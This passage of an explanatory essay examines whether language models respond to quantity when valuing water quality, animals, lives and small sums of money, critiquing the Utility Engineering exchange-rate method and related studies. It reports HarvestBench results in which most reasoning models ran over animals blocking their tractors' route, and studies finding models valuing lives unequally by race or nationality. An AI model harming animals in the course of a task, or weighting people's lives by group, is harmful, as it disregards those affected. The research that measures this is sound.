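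A vote is not a sum of money, so Alexander and Kling derive one from the way support falls as the tax rises. They fit the curve

Pr(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(α − βt))),

where t is the tax, α reflects support when the policy is free and β how quickly support falls. At a tax of α ÷ β the exponent is zero and the odds are even, and that tax is the estimated willingness to pay. They also use a simpler rule, the first tax at which fewer than half the votes are yes.

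Two of the models could not be tested for scope sensitivity. In the first round, Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for a family earning $75,000. GPT-4o mini voted yes 87 per cent of the time at that price. These votes don't show the most that either model would accept, so there are no amounts to compare. Alexander and Kling had not yet swapped the order of the answers, and a bias towards saying yes could explain why a higher tax made little or no difference to the votes.

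The other four passed the easier tests. Bringing all water to Level 2 achieves everything that Level 3 does and more, and across all six models the stronger policy was valued lower only once, in a noisy result from Haiku. The models also valued the distant watershed less than the family's own in every scored comparison.

The models did worse when the area grew. Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o gave the full region a lower value than the home watershed inside it in five of their eight combined comparisons. In the clearest case, Sonnet 4.5 advised a family with an income of $35,000 to pay up to $1,620 a year for its own watershed but only $919 for the whole region. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every comparison that Alexander and Kling could score with the simpler rule.

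Passing only requires that the larger area be valued at least as much as the smaller one. The fitted estimates for a family earning $75,000 show how weak the response was. The table compares them with the averages for people in the original survey. Elasticities are calculated between the home watershed and a region 25 times its size.

| Policy and respondent | Home watershed | Distant watershed of equal size | Full region | Elasticity |
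|---|---|---|---|---|
| One level better: Sonnet 5 | $1,155 | $462 | $1,463 | 0.07 |
| One level better: Terra | $1,623 | $925 | $2,066 | 0.07 |
| One level better: people | $316 | $165 | $300 | −0.02 |
| At least Level 3: Sonnet 5 | $1,220 | $485 | $1,058 | −0.04 |
| At least Level 3: Terra | $1,184 | $541 | $1,747 | 0.12 |
| At least Level 3: people | $217 | $95 | $207 | −0.01 |

With an elasticity of 1, Sonnet 5 would advise the family to spend $28,875 a year on clean water, well over a third of its income. That is the wrong standard here, because families reasonably care most about the water near home. A fairer comparison is between the amount each model added for the whole region and the amount it put on one distant watershed. The region consists of the home watershed and about 24 others of the same size. Sonnet 5 valued improving one of those others by a level at $462, but it valued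 improving the full region at only $308 more than improving the home watershed alone. Terra added $443 for the region, less than half of the $925 it put on a single distant watershed.

The standard errors, mostly between $50 and $160, are too large to establish that 24 distant watersheds add less value than one. But the region's extra value falls short of 24 times the price of one by far more than these errors could explain. A tight budget explains some of the gap, as does the economic principle that a family will pay less for one improvement after buying another. But the home watershed and one distant one would together cost Sonnet 5's family about 2 per cent of its income, so the family could afford to pay a good deal more for the other 23.

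People responded even less to the size of the region, though the factor of 25 is only approximate for them because their watersheds varied in size. Sonnet 5 and Terra differed from people mainly in the size of the sums, which averaged about four and six times the human figures. Alexander and Kling point out that a model could pass all their tests with a rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance. Such a rule would also produce nearly the same amount for a watershed and a region, since both contain the family's home.

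The amounts depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an earlier round, Alexander and Kling asked the four older models directly for the highest tax a family earning $100,000 should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650 across the nine policies, although it voted for $3,000 on behalf of a poorer family. GPT-4o's answers were 2.3 times as high when it could reason before naming a figure. By comparison, expanding the Level 3 policy from the home watershed to the full region lowered GPT-4o's fitted value by a tenth, from $2,945 to $2,657.

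These results come from only one survey about one good. In many comparisons, both amounts were above the top tax of $3,000, so the comparison could not fail. The estimates for watersheds and for the region at $75,000 come from rounds about a week apart, and the developers may have updated Sonnet 5 or Terra in between. But the same-day comparisons for a family on $35,000 had the same results.

### Animals

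No published study appears to have asked language models the bird question in its original form. Several recent tests are similar, but none both varies the number of animals and asks for an amount. *ANIMA*, an animal-welfare benchmark described in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), includes scope sensitivity among its 13 criteria. A second model judges whether an answer prioritizes severe harm over minor harm and many animals over fewer, and marks it pass or fail. An answer can pass by mentioning that more animals are at stake, even if it doesn't show how much more they count.

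*Greener Than Humans?* (2026) asked models 11 willingness-to-pay questions about carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus emissions, freshwater and ecosystems, in order to compare how the models weigh money against the environment.

In the game *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each drive a pair of tractors harvesting corn. When an animal blocks the route, the model can drive over it without penalty or swerve, which usually uses 2 units of fuel from a starting supply of about 200. When instructed to behave morally, the models killed between 0.4 per cent (GPT-5.6 Terra) and 98.8 per cent (GPT-4o mini) of the animals. Without that instruction, all six of the reasoning models that Brazilek and colleagues compared killed more than 84 per cent. Four of six models also changed how often they swerved when the amount of fuel needed to swerve changed.

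Every stop involves a single pig, boar or goose, so these choices reveal something about what a model will give up for one animal. A fresh copy of the model makes each decision, with no memory of the previous ones. Even if a model runs over twenty animals in a shift, the total therefore doesn't show what it would give up to save twenty at once.

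## Logarithmic utility inferred from forced choices

Researchers can also study how a model values larger numbers without asking it to name a sum of money. They ask it to choose between two outcomes, repeat this for thousands of pairs, and work out which values would best explain the choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this method to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models in *Utility Engineering*. Their best-known claim is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

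The claim depends on the finding that, in GPT-4o's choices, the utility of N units of a good appears to rise with the logarithm of N. This would be a mathematically precise form of scope insensitivity, since a model that valued lives this way would value an increase from 1 to 10 lives as much as an increase from 1 million to 10 million.

### From choices to a curve

Each exchange-rate experiment combines every good in a set, such as lives in different countries, animal species or the wellbeing of particular people, with every quantity in another set to give outcomes of the form "N units of X". In the experiments on lives, N people of a particular nationality or religion are saved from terminal illness, so a question might ask the model to choose between saving 600 Christians and saving 500 Muslims. In other outcomes, the model receives money. Mazeika explained in an online discussion of the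 paper that these outcomes served as a measuring stick to make the estimates more precise.

The model then answers forced-choice questions. Each prompt presents two options as observations about the state of the world, asks which implied state the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. Some models favour a particular letter, so the team asks each question ten times with the options in each order. If a model picks the 600 Christians in 14 of the 20 answers, it prefers them with a probability of 70 per cent.

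A random utility model turns these percentages into values. It gives each option a mean utility and some noise, and assumes that the model picks whichever option has the higher utility on that occasion. Mazeika and colleagues use the Thurstonian version, in which the noise follows a normal distribution. The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²)),

where μ is an option's mean utility, σ is the standard deviation of its noise, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts the result into a probability. Suppose that x and y have means of 1.2 and 0.7 and standard deviations of 0.3 and 0.4. The means differ by 0.5 and the combined noise is also 0.5. Φ(1) is 0.84, so the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time. A computer adjusts the means and standard deviations until the predicted probabilities match the observed ones as closely as possible.

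To limit the number of queries, the NeurIPS 2025 version of *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika and colleagues) by default compares only 2M log₂ M pairs for M outcomes. For the 500 outcomes in the main experiments, that is about 9,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs, or 7 per cent. The program prioritises pairs that have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. A model may therefore never have to choose between saving one person and saving a thousand from the same country. In that case, the program estimates both utilities from comparisons with other outcomes.

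Only after this do the researchers take account of quantity. For each good, they fit the curve

U(N) = a ln N + b

to the estimated mean utilities. The intercept b is the utility of one unit, because ln 1 is 0. The slope a measures how strongly utility responds to quantity. Each doubling adds 0.69a, and each tenfold increase adds 2.3a.

Mazeika and colleagues illustrate the fit by plotting GPT-4o's utilities for different amounts of wellbeing given to different individuals. They measure wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health, and report that the logarithmic curve fits very closely. They leave out exchange rates for any good whose fit has a mean squared error above 0.05.

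This rule removes the worst fits, but a good whose utility rises only a little can pass it with almost any shape of curve. Suppose the quantities are 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and utility rises linearly with quantity, by 0.9 in total, on a scale from about −3 to 3. The best-fitting logarithmic curve has a mean squared error of about 0.046, so the good stays in the analysis and is treated as if its utility were logarithmic. The close fit for GPT-4o is better evidence than merely passing the rule, but it is for years of wellbeing, not the lives used in the American and Japanese comparison.

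The utilities also predict GPT-4o's choices well in general. Mazeika and colleagues report that the predictions were correct for 92.0 per cent of pairs held back from the fitting, compared with 50.3 per cent when the answers were random. But this only tests whether the outcomes are in the right order, so a curve of a quite different shape would do just as well if it kept that order.

### What logarithmic utility implies

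If utility grows as a ln(N), where N is the number of lives saved, going from 1 to 10 lives adds 2.3a, and so does going from 1 million to 10 million. Nine extra people therefore count for as much as nine million. Each further life also adds less than the one before. The second adds 0.69a and the thousandth about 0.001a, roughly a 700th as much. However, a curve fitted to hundreds of lives may not keep its shape up to ten million.

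More follows if the utilities obey the expected-utility rule, under which a gamble is worth the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For an even chance of saving 1 or 10,000 people, the logarithms average to

½ ln 1 + ½ ln 10,000 = ln 100.

The values of a and b don't affect this comparison. The model should therefore be indifferent between the gamble and saving 100 people for certain, even though the gamble saves 5,000.5 people on average. Someone who values every life equally would take the gamble unless the certain option saved more than 5,000 people.

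Logarithmic utility gives absurd results when a gamble might save nobody. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an even chance of saving 10 million people or none would be worth less than saving one person for certain. Replacing N with N + 1 removes the infinity, but the gamble would still be worth only as much as saving about 3,160 people for certain.

A logarithm fitted to choices does not give an elasticity comparable with those for birds or clean water. Elasticity compares percentage changes, and a percentage change in value requires a meaningful zero. The Thurstonian scale has none, because adding 5 to every utility leaves every predicted choice the same. Suppose a is 0.5 and b is 0. Between 10 and 100 lives, utility rises from 1.15 to 2.30, an elasticity of 0.30. After adding 5, it rises from 6.15 to 7.30, an elasticity of 0.07.

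### How a flat curve inflates exchange rates

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that the fitted curves treat as equal to a given number of units of another. To find how many lives in group 2 are equal to N₁ lives in group 1, set their utilities equal,

a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ = a₂ ln N₂ + b₂,

and solve for N₂:

N₂ = exp[(a₁ ln N₁ + b₁ − b₂) ÷ a₂].

If both curves have the same slope a, the rate N₂ ÷ N₁ is exp[(b₁ − b₂) ÷ a], whatever the number of lives. If the slopes differ, the rate changes with that number. The table uses invented curves with a₁ = 0.5, b₁ = 1.0, a₂ = 0.4 and b₂ = 0.6.

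| Lives saved in group 1 | Equivalent lives in group 2 | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 48 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 859 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 15,300 | 15.3 |

A researcher who started from one life would report a mild preference for group 1, while a researcher who started from a thousand lives would report a strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate for each pair of goods, though one reader of the paper could not work out exactly how. That rate is a fair summary if the slopes are nearly equal, but not if they differ as much as in this example.

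Even when the two slopes are equal, their steepness affects the exchange rate, because the formula divides by the slope and then exponentiates. Suppose that saving one person in group 1 has a utility 0.2 higher than saving one person in group 2. The exchange rate is 1.2 with a slope of 1, 2.7 with a slope of 0.2, 7.4 with a slope of 0.1 and about 55 with a slope of 0.05. If the number of people saved had no effect on a model's utilities, even the slightest preference for one group would produce an infinite exchange rate.

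So a rate of ten American lives to one Japanese life need not mean that GPT-4o strongly prefers to save Japanese people. With equal slopes, it means that the difference in utility between one Japanese and one American life is 2.3 times the slope. Suppose that the combined noise in each choice is 1, and compare two possible models:

| Slope | Utility gap between one Japanese and one American life | Chooses one Japanese over one American | Chooses ten Americans over one American | Exchange rate |
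|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 99% | 99% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 59% | 59% | 10 |

The model with the steep curve has a strong national preference and responds to the number of people saved. The model with the flat curve hardly distinguishes between the nationalities, but it chooses to save ten people over one from the same country only 59 per cent of the time. Its main fault is scope insensitivity, although the exchange rate makes it look as biased as the other model. The slopes or the raw choice percentages would show which model GPT-4o resembles more.

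A flat slope magnifies errors in the same way. A mean squared error of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in a utility. An error of that size in b makes the exchange rate wrong by a factor of 1.25 when the slope is 1 and by a factor of 9.4 when it is 0.1.

### Valuing more or telling numbers apart

Even a perfect logarithmic fit might not show how much a model values additional lives. The predicted choices depend only on the size of a utility difference relative to the noise, so multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by ten leaves them unchanged. The scale measures how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another, which is not necessarily how much better it considers that outcome.

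Imagine a model that values every life equally but reads numbers imprecisely, with an error proportional to their size. It might take 100 for 80 or 125, and 1 million for 800,000 or 1.25 million. It would then choose 200 lives over 100 just as often as 2 million over 1 million. If each life is worth k to this model, the value it perceives in N lives is kN times a random factor. It picks the option with the higher perceived value, which is also the option with the higher logarithm:

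ln(perceived value) = ln N + ln k + noise.

If this noise follows a normal distribution, the choices fit a Thurstonian model exactly, with a mean utility of ln N + ln k. Researchers would therefore infer logarithmic utility from a language model whose valuations were exactly proportional to N. They would also infer it from valuations that followed a power curve, kNᵃ, because the logarithm of that curve is a ln N + ln k. The logarithmic pattern could come from how language models represent numbers rather than from what they value.

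On this account, two groups whose lives are worth k₁ and k₂ have curves with the same slope, so the exchange rate keeps its ordinary meaning and equals k₁ ÷ k₂ at every quantity. If a model's curves had clearly different slopes for lives in different countries, imprecise reading of numbers could not fully explain them.

Mazeika argues that the method didn't force the utilities into a logarithmic shape. The Thurstonian fit estimates a separate utility for each outcome and doesn't use the fact that saving 500 people and saving 600 are amounts of the same good. A reader had suggested building the logarithm into this fit, which would leave far fewer numbers to estimate. Mazeika preferred to fit the logarithm afterwards so that the team could check the shape instead of assuming it. He compared this to their finding that GPT-4o's choices between immediate and delayed money closely follow a hyperbolic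 curve, which the method didn't impose either.

This is good evidence against the suspicion that the researchers built in the logarithmic shape, at least for the goods that passed the error rule. What the shape means is still unclear, because a model that valued each unit equally but misread quantities by amounts proportional to their size would produce a logarithm just as naturally.

Gambles could distinguish between the two explanations. A model with truly logarithmic values should treat an even chance of saving 1 or 10,000 people as equal to saving 100 for certain, whereas a model that values lives equally should treat the gamble as equal to saving about 5,000. With a slope of 0.5, those two answers are almost 2 units of utility apart.

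Mazeika and colleagues tested gambles by comparing the utility that each model's choices implied for a gamble with the average utility of its outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. The average difference in their plot ranges from about 1.0 to about 0.3, so the better models are consistent enough for a test on lives to be informative. The result is also some evidence that the utilities measure more than reliability, since averaging them helps predict choices about gambles. But the gambles they describe involve things like money and election results, and none offers a chance of saving different numbers of people.

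### Disagreements about the questions

Most of the objections on LessWrong were about what the questions measure. One reader pointed out that people who hear that GPT-4o would "trade" ten American lives for one Japanese life will expect it to act that way, perhaps by recommending such sacrifices in a war, weighting charities accordingly, or accepting ten times as many workplace deaths if the workers were American. The experiment tested none of these. The model had to pick a letter, as would a person who rejected the premise of the question. The experiment then fitted curves to the model's choices and calculated where two curves were equal.

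Defenders of the method replied that behavioural economists commonly use forced choices, and that a random utility model correctly records an arbitrary pick as indifference. Mazeika and colleagues had also asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This shows that the preferences do not depend entirely on the A-or-B format, but the open questions were still hypothetical.

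Another reader reran the experiments with the released code and argued that the models may misunderstand what they are choosing. In the original prompt, a model chooses which of two states of the world it would prefer, and each option mentions only one group. A model could treat the options as two pieces of news, without assuming that the other group will die. The reader found an apparent example in GPT-4o-mini, which 68 per cent of the time chose to receive $30 over the rescue of one Muslim from terminal illness. Its stated reasons were that the money would benefit it directly and that the question gave no information about how the rescue would affect the wider world.

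That result was unstable. When the reader swapped the options, GPT-4o-mini almost always chose the rescue. Mazeika tried the question and got the rescue more than 95 per cent of the time, but when the reader repeated it, the results alternated between about 60 per cent for the money and about 90 per cent for the rescue. Mazeika and the reader agreed that sums of money ranked near the bottom overall, so this result does not show that the model values a life at less than $30.

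The reader then rewrote the options to say what happens to the people the model does not choose. One option might now say that 600 Christians are saved and 500 Muslims die, and the other that 500 Muslims are saved and 600 Christians die. With this wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the rescue over the $30 more than 99.9 per cent of the time in either order. GPT-4o's exchange rates also moved much closer to equality:

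| Value of one life to GPT-4o | Original wording | Wording that states who dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nigerian, in Japanese lives | 1.87 | 1.21 |
| American, in Japanese lives | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Muslim, in atheist lives | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Christian, in atheist lives | 0.17 | 0.73 |

One Japanese life was worth about 6.2 American lives under the original wording and 1.7 under the new one. The ratio between Nigerian and American lives fell from about 12 to about 2. The order of the groups stayed the same in both comparisons, which suggests some real preference, but its size depends heavily on the wording.

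These changes could reflect a weaker preference between nationalities or a steeper response to numbers. On the logarithmic scale, the difference between Japanese and American lives fell to less than a third of its former size relative to the slope, which either explanation could produce. A steeper response is plausible because the new wording puts both numbers in both options, making them easier to compare. The exchange rates alone are not enough to tell which happened, so they don't establish that GPT-4o became less biased.

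Mazeika replied that the team had deliberately written the options as news, to be judged against an assumed normal state of the world. He would not expect identical utilities if the prompt specified who dies, because the options would then describe different states. He also said that the team had tried adding that the people "would otherwise die", and that this made little difference. He thought this phrase made it clear enough that the model was choosing which group survives.

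The critic thought these answers were inconsistent, and noted that the chart of countries in the team's released notebook used data collected without the added phrase. If the options are news, they also carry information about the world. News that a malaria patient was saved in the United States, where the disease is rare, may suggest an outbreak, while the same news from Nigeria, where it is common, would not. Someone could therefore prefer the Nigerian news while valuing both patients equally. Mazeika answered that the actual questions mention only terminal illness, which exists everywhere. This weakens the malaria example, but it does not explain why stating who dies changed the rates so much.

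The wording can also affect who the model takes the recipient to be. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o values its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The critic found that GPT-4o-mini valued wellbeing for "you" much more when no note explained that "you" meant an AI assistant, so without the note it may have taken "you" to mean a human.

The team found that utilities were stable when it translated the questions into other languages, introduced typing errors, relabelled the options or placed the questions after long software logs. It measured stability by the correlation between the utilities in each version, which can stay high even when exchange rates change a lot. With a slope of 0.25, for example, the fall from 6.2 to 1.7 American lives per Japanese life requires the gap in utility between them to shrink only from about 0.46 to 0.13. This change is small on a scale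 from −3 to 3 and would barely affect a correlation across hundreds of unrelated outcomes.

### Order effects and misplaced sums of money

Even capable models sometimes gave the same letter when the order of the options was reversed. GPT-4o tended to answer A in these cases, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet B. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to pick something. For example, GPT-4o always chose $10,000 over a car and the car over $1,000, but when the sum was $3,000 it answered A in both orders. Averaging the two orders turns a constant A into a 50 per cent preference for each option, and the researchers found that this made the utilities fit better across a wide range of models.

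The car example supports their interpretation, but averaging can also hide a weak response to quantity. Suppose a model slightly prefers saving 600 people to saving 500 from the same country, but has a stronger tendency to answer A. It will answer A in both orders, and the fit will treat the two outcomes as equally good. Only differences large enough to overcome this tendency will affect the fit. The model's estimated curve could then be flatter than its underlying preference, which would make the exchange rates correspondingly larger.

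The critic who reran the code also noticed that the fit sometimes put quantities in the wrong order, for instance giving $600,000 a higher utility than $800,000. The models generally got such pairs right when asked directly, so the mistake probably came from the estimation. It could still distort other estimates, because an outcome with too high a utility raises the estimates for outcomes that do well in comparisons with it.

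Mazeika attributed these errors to noise and the limited number of comparisons. When the team compared every pair, the sums often came out in the right order. From memory, he put the correlation between utilities from the smaller sample and those from the full set at 0.90 to 0.97. Errors between neighbouring sums should also have little effect on a slope estimated over several powers of ten, and the critic accepted that they would probably mostly cancel out.

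The critic suggested a pilot study in which models would choose between different amounts of the same good. This would be the most direct scope test in the forced-choice format. If a model often failed to choose the larger number of lives, that would be strong evidence of insensitivity. But if it always chose the larger number, as the critic expected, the answers would show only that it considers more lives better, not how much better.

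### The same method on newer models

The NeurIPS version of *Utility Engineering* moves the exchange rates to an appendix. Mazeika had said in the online discussion that letting models reason before answering brought the rates much closer to 1.

In October 2025 the blogger Arctotherium repeated the experiments on newer models using a similar method and again found large differences between groups (*LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*). Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued saving a white person from terminal illness at one eighth as much as saving a black person and one eighteenth as much as saving a South Asian person. GPT-5 treated most racial groups almost equally but valued white lives at about a twentieth of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave similar results to GPT-5. Only xAI's Grok 4 Fast was roughly even across race and sex.

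These rates show that the pattern is not unique to GPT-4o, but they don't show how well a logarithm fits the newer models. They also depend on the slope, as the original rates do. GPT-5's factor of 20 corresponds to a utility gap of 3.0 if the slope is 1, but only 0.3 if the slope is 0.1.

The most extreme result came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which valued undocumented immigrants about 7,000 times as highly as agents of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The natural logarithm of 7,000 is 8.9, so with a slope of 1 the two groups would have to be 8.9 units of utility apart, more than the whole range of about 6 in the original paper. If the newer utilities covered a similar range, the slope must have been below about 0.7, and probably well below it, since the two groups are unlikely to be at opposite ends of the scale. A ratio in the thousands therefore suggests that the model responds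 weakly to the number of people, as well as preferring one group to the other.

In the same experiment, Haiku 4.5 valued "illegal aliens" about 100 times as highly as ICE agents, and "undocumented immigrants" about 70 times as highly as "illegal aliens", although the two terms describe largely the same people. The model was therefore responding at least partly to the tone of the words. A model that reacted strongly to a label and weakly to the number beside it would produce ratios this large.

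Grok 4 Fast's even treatment of the groups is not evidence that it responds to the number of lives at stake. Two groups with identical utility curves have an exchange rate of 1 whether the curves are steep or nearly flat. A model could value a Nigerian and an American equally and still barely distinguish between saving ten of them and saving ten thousand.

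## Rating one amount alone or several together

People may respond weakly to quantity because they care little about the number or because they can't tell whether it is large. Few people who read that a plan would save 20,000 birds know how many birds such plans usually save. If they see it beside plans to save 2,000 and 200,000, they can judge its size against the others.

In 1996, the psychologist Christopher Hsee based his evaluability hypothesis on this difference. People can judge a percentage alone, as in the refugee-camp question, because they know it cannot exceed 100. A count has no such limit, so it has little influence on their judgment in separate evaluation, where they see one option on its own. In joint evaluation, where they see several options side by side, they can judge each count by comparing it with the others.

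People's preferences can therefore reverse when they see both options together. Suppose one plan saves 90 per cent of a colony of 1,000 birds and another saves 30 per cent of a colony of 10,000. The first plan may get higher ratings when each person sees only one, but people who see both may notice that the second saves 3,000 birds and the first only 900.

Each shopper in the bird survey saw only one number. If Hsee is right, their answers show that 200,000 birds make about the same impression as 2,000 when each number is seen alone, but not that the shoppers would have been indifferent between the two programmes if they had seen both.

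A language model that answers each question in a new chat is also evaluating separately. The water-quality votes suggest that it can still judge some numbers easily. Alexander and Kling put each policy to the models in a separate prompt. The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, hardly raised their valuations when the area became 25 times larger, but they responded strongly to the family's income. Between $35,000 and $75,000, their fitted willingness to pay had an income elasticity of 1.0 to 2.2, whereas surveys of people usually find an elasticity well below 1. The reason may be that a model can compare an annual tax with the annual income stated in the same prompt, but has nothing similar to compare the size of a region with. This explanation is untested, because nobody showed the models several areas together.

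### Small wins and losses in three settings

The clearest comparison of separate and joint evaluation in language models comes from *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026). Marks and Vollberg asked nine post-trained models and one base model how they would feel about winning or losing 20 amounts between £0.20 and £12. In the story, the model picks one of two shapes at random and wins (or loses) the stated amount if it picks the correct one. It then rates how it will feel on a scale from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). Marks and Vollberg treat the ratings as a record of how a model translates outcomes into the language of feeling, not as evidence that it feels anything.

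All ten models rated each amount alone, in a separate prompt. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts in two other settings. In one, each prompt asked for a single rating but began with the earlier questions and the model's answers. In the other, a single prompt listed all 40 wins and losses, and the model returned a numbered list of ratings. Marks and Vollberg ran each post-trained model 30 times in every setting used for that model.

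They then fitted a power curve to the ratings:

rating = β × xᵖ for a win of £x, and −β × xᵖ for a loss,

with separate values of β and p for wins and losses. β is the size of the rating at £1. The exponent p is the elasticity of the rating. Unlike the utilities fitted to forced choices, these ratings have a natural zero, the point between happy and unhappy, so an elasticity makes sense.

When the post-trained models rated amounts alone, their exponents ran from 0.01 to 0.37. A tenfold larger sum raises the rating by 2 per cent with an exponent of 0.01, about 1.6-fold with 0.2, and about 2.3-fold with 0.37. The models that also saw other amounts responded far more strongly. An exponent of 0.95 is typical of ratings made from a full list, and with it a tenfold larger sum raises the rating about ninefold. The table gives the fitted exponents for these two models and the ratings of three wins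 calculated from the fitted curves.

| Model and setting | Exponent for wins | Exponent for losses | Win £0.20 | Win £1 | Win £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, each amount alone | 0.16 | 0.17 | 21 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-5 nano, earlier ratings in view | 0.34 | 0.45 | 12 | 21 | 48 |
| GPT-5 nano, all amounts together | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 18 |
| Kimi K2.5, each amount alone | 0.20 | 0.17 | 13 | 18 | 30 |
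| Kimi K2.5, earlier ratings in view | 0.56 | 0.53 | 4.5 | 11 | 44 |
| Kimi K2.5, all amounts together | 0.96 | 0.87 | 1.0 | 4.6 | 50 |

When models could see their earlier ratings, some runs were nearly proportional to the sums, while others jumped to a high rating at the smallest sums and stayed there. A curve that rises and then levels off was the best fit for 7 of Kimi's 30 runs and 9 of GPT-5 nano's. The order of the questions may partly explain this, because a model has no other amounts for comparison when it makes its first rating. If it gives 30 to a win of 50p, it has only 20 points left for everything larger. A model given the whole list can avoid this problem, because it makes every rating with the largest amount in view.

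Rating amounts together also changed how the models treated losses. When they rated amounts alone, eight of the nine post-trained models rated a £1 win more strongly than a £1 loss. People given the same task rate wins and losses about equally. When all the amounts were rated together, the difference disappeared for GPT-5 nano, and Kimi rated losses slightly more strongly than wins.

Marks and Vollberg repeated the experiment with these two models in a setting closer to ordinary life. In the scenario, a trading app shows that a stock has moved by between 0.2 and 12 per cent, and the user can't remember whether they own it. The model rates how it would feel, in the user's place, to find that it does. The exponents were 0.26 to 0.43 when the model rated one stock at a time, 0.52 to 0.68 when it could also see earlier ratings, and 0.98 to 0.99 when it rated a full list together.

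The higher exponents for single stocks are consistent with evaluability, because financial news gives readers some idea of how far a stock usually moves in a day, but they have no such guide for judging a £3 win in an experiment. The two stories also differ in other ways, so this is only a plausible explanation.

Marks and Vollberg tested the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, only on amounts shown alone, and its exponent was about 0.07. A tenfold larger sum raised its rating by only 17 per cent, so flat ratings can occur without post-training. Marks and Vollberg call the result preliminary. They collected it in February 2026 with an earlier version of the prompt that did not state the 50 per cent chance of winning, and the provider withdrew the model before they could test it again.

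### Room on the scale

Part of the flatness comes from the scale, which stops at 50. GPT-4o mini's fitted rating for winning 20p is about 46, so the model had almost no room to rate £12 higher. Gemini 3 Flash rated every win from £6 to £12 near the maximum.

But the limit can't explain all of it. Gemini's ratings of losses in the same range averaged about half of the available 50 points, and their exponent was still only 0.35. Kimi rated a £12 win shown alone at about 30, which left about 20 points unused.

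A more basic difficulty is that a model rating one amount is not shown the others. If it gives 27 to a win of £1, a proportional rating for £12 would be 324, which is above the top of the scale. Proportional ratings would fit only if the model treated £12 as the largest sum in the experiment, or kept the top of the scale for something like a lottery jackpot and rated all these wins close to zero. None of the models rated them all that low. GPT-4o mini gave 46 to a win of 20p, which suggests that it was responding mainly to the word "win", much as someone in Kahneman's account responds to the picture of one oil-soaked bird.

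Flat ratings of happiness are not necessarily a mistake, either. Few people would say that winning £12 made them exactly twelve times as happy as winning £1 would. The standard of proportionality that applies to equal lives doesn't apply to feelings about small sums of money. The stronger reason for concern is that ratings of the same amount changed so much depending on whether it was shown alone. GPT-5 nano's average rating of a £1 win fell from 27 to 1.6 when the other amounts appeared beside it.

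### A straight line without a valuation

A model can produce ratings that rise in proportion to the amounts by simple arithmetic, so such ratings don't necessarily show better judgment. In 25 of its 30 runs with the full list, GPT-5 nano gave the amount itself as the rating, rounded to a whole number, such as 12 for winning £12 and −12 for losing it. In the other five runs, its ratings also followed a straight line, but a steeper one. The average rating for a £12 win was 18, which is consistent with a rating of about 50 in those five runs.

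Kimi's fitted curve also reaches 50 at £12. A model can get this result by giving the largest sum the highest rating and scaling the rest in proportion. Either this method or simply copying the amounts as ratings gives an exponent close to 1, even if the model has no view about how much better it is to win £12 than £1. GPT-5 nano copied the percentages in 13 of its 30 runs in the stock experiment.

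The models did this even though the shape-picking prompt included an instruction to treat each trial as "a separate, independent scenario". The request for a bare list of whole numbers may have encouraged them to spread their ratings out. Marks and Vollberg acknowledge that the format changed at the same time as the chance to compare, and they rely on the runs where the model could see earlier ratings to separate the two effects. In those runs, the model still answered one question at a time in the usual format, and its exponents rose to between 0.34 and 0.56. Comparison alone therefore seems to raise the exponents, but it is hard to say how much of the further rise to about 0.95 comes from the list format.

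People also tend to spread their ratings over the available range when they judge a set of items, so a model that scales its ratings to the list is like a human participant in this respect. But this scaling makes the exponent of 0.98 poor evidence that GPT-5 nano values money in proportion to its amount. The same caution applies to GPT-3.5, whose suggested spending on a staff problem rose in proportion to the number affected once all the questions were in one chat.

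### Ratings beside choices

Marks and Vollberg also had the models choose between a sure amount and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Some gambles were between a win and a loss, and the sure amount was £0. Others were between a win and nothing, with a smaller win as the sure amount, or between a loss and nothing, with a smaller loss as the sure amount. The table compares each model's exponent for amounts rated alone with how often it took gambles that were better on average than the sure amount, and how often it took ones that were worse.

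| Model | Exponent for wins | Exponent for losses | Took the better gamble | Took the worse gamble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.03 | 0.01 | 82.9% | 53.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 83.5% | 10.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 97.2% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.35 | 96.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.16 | 0.17 | 99.9% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 94.3% | 10.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.22 | 0.37 | 31.9% | 22.8% |
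| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 99.2% | 2.6% |

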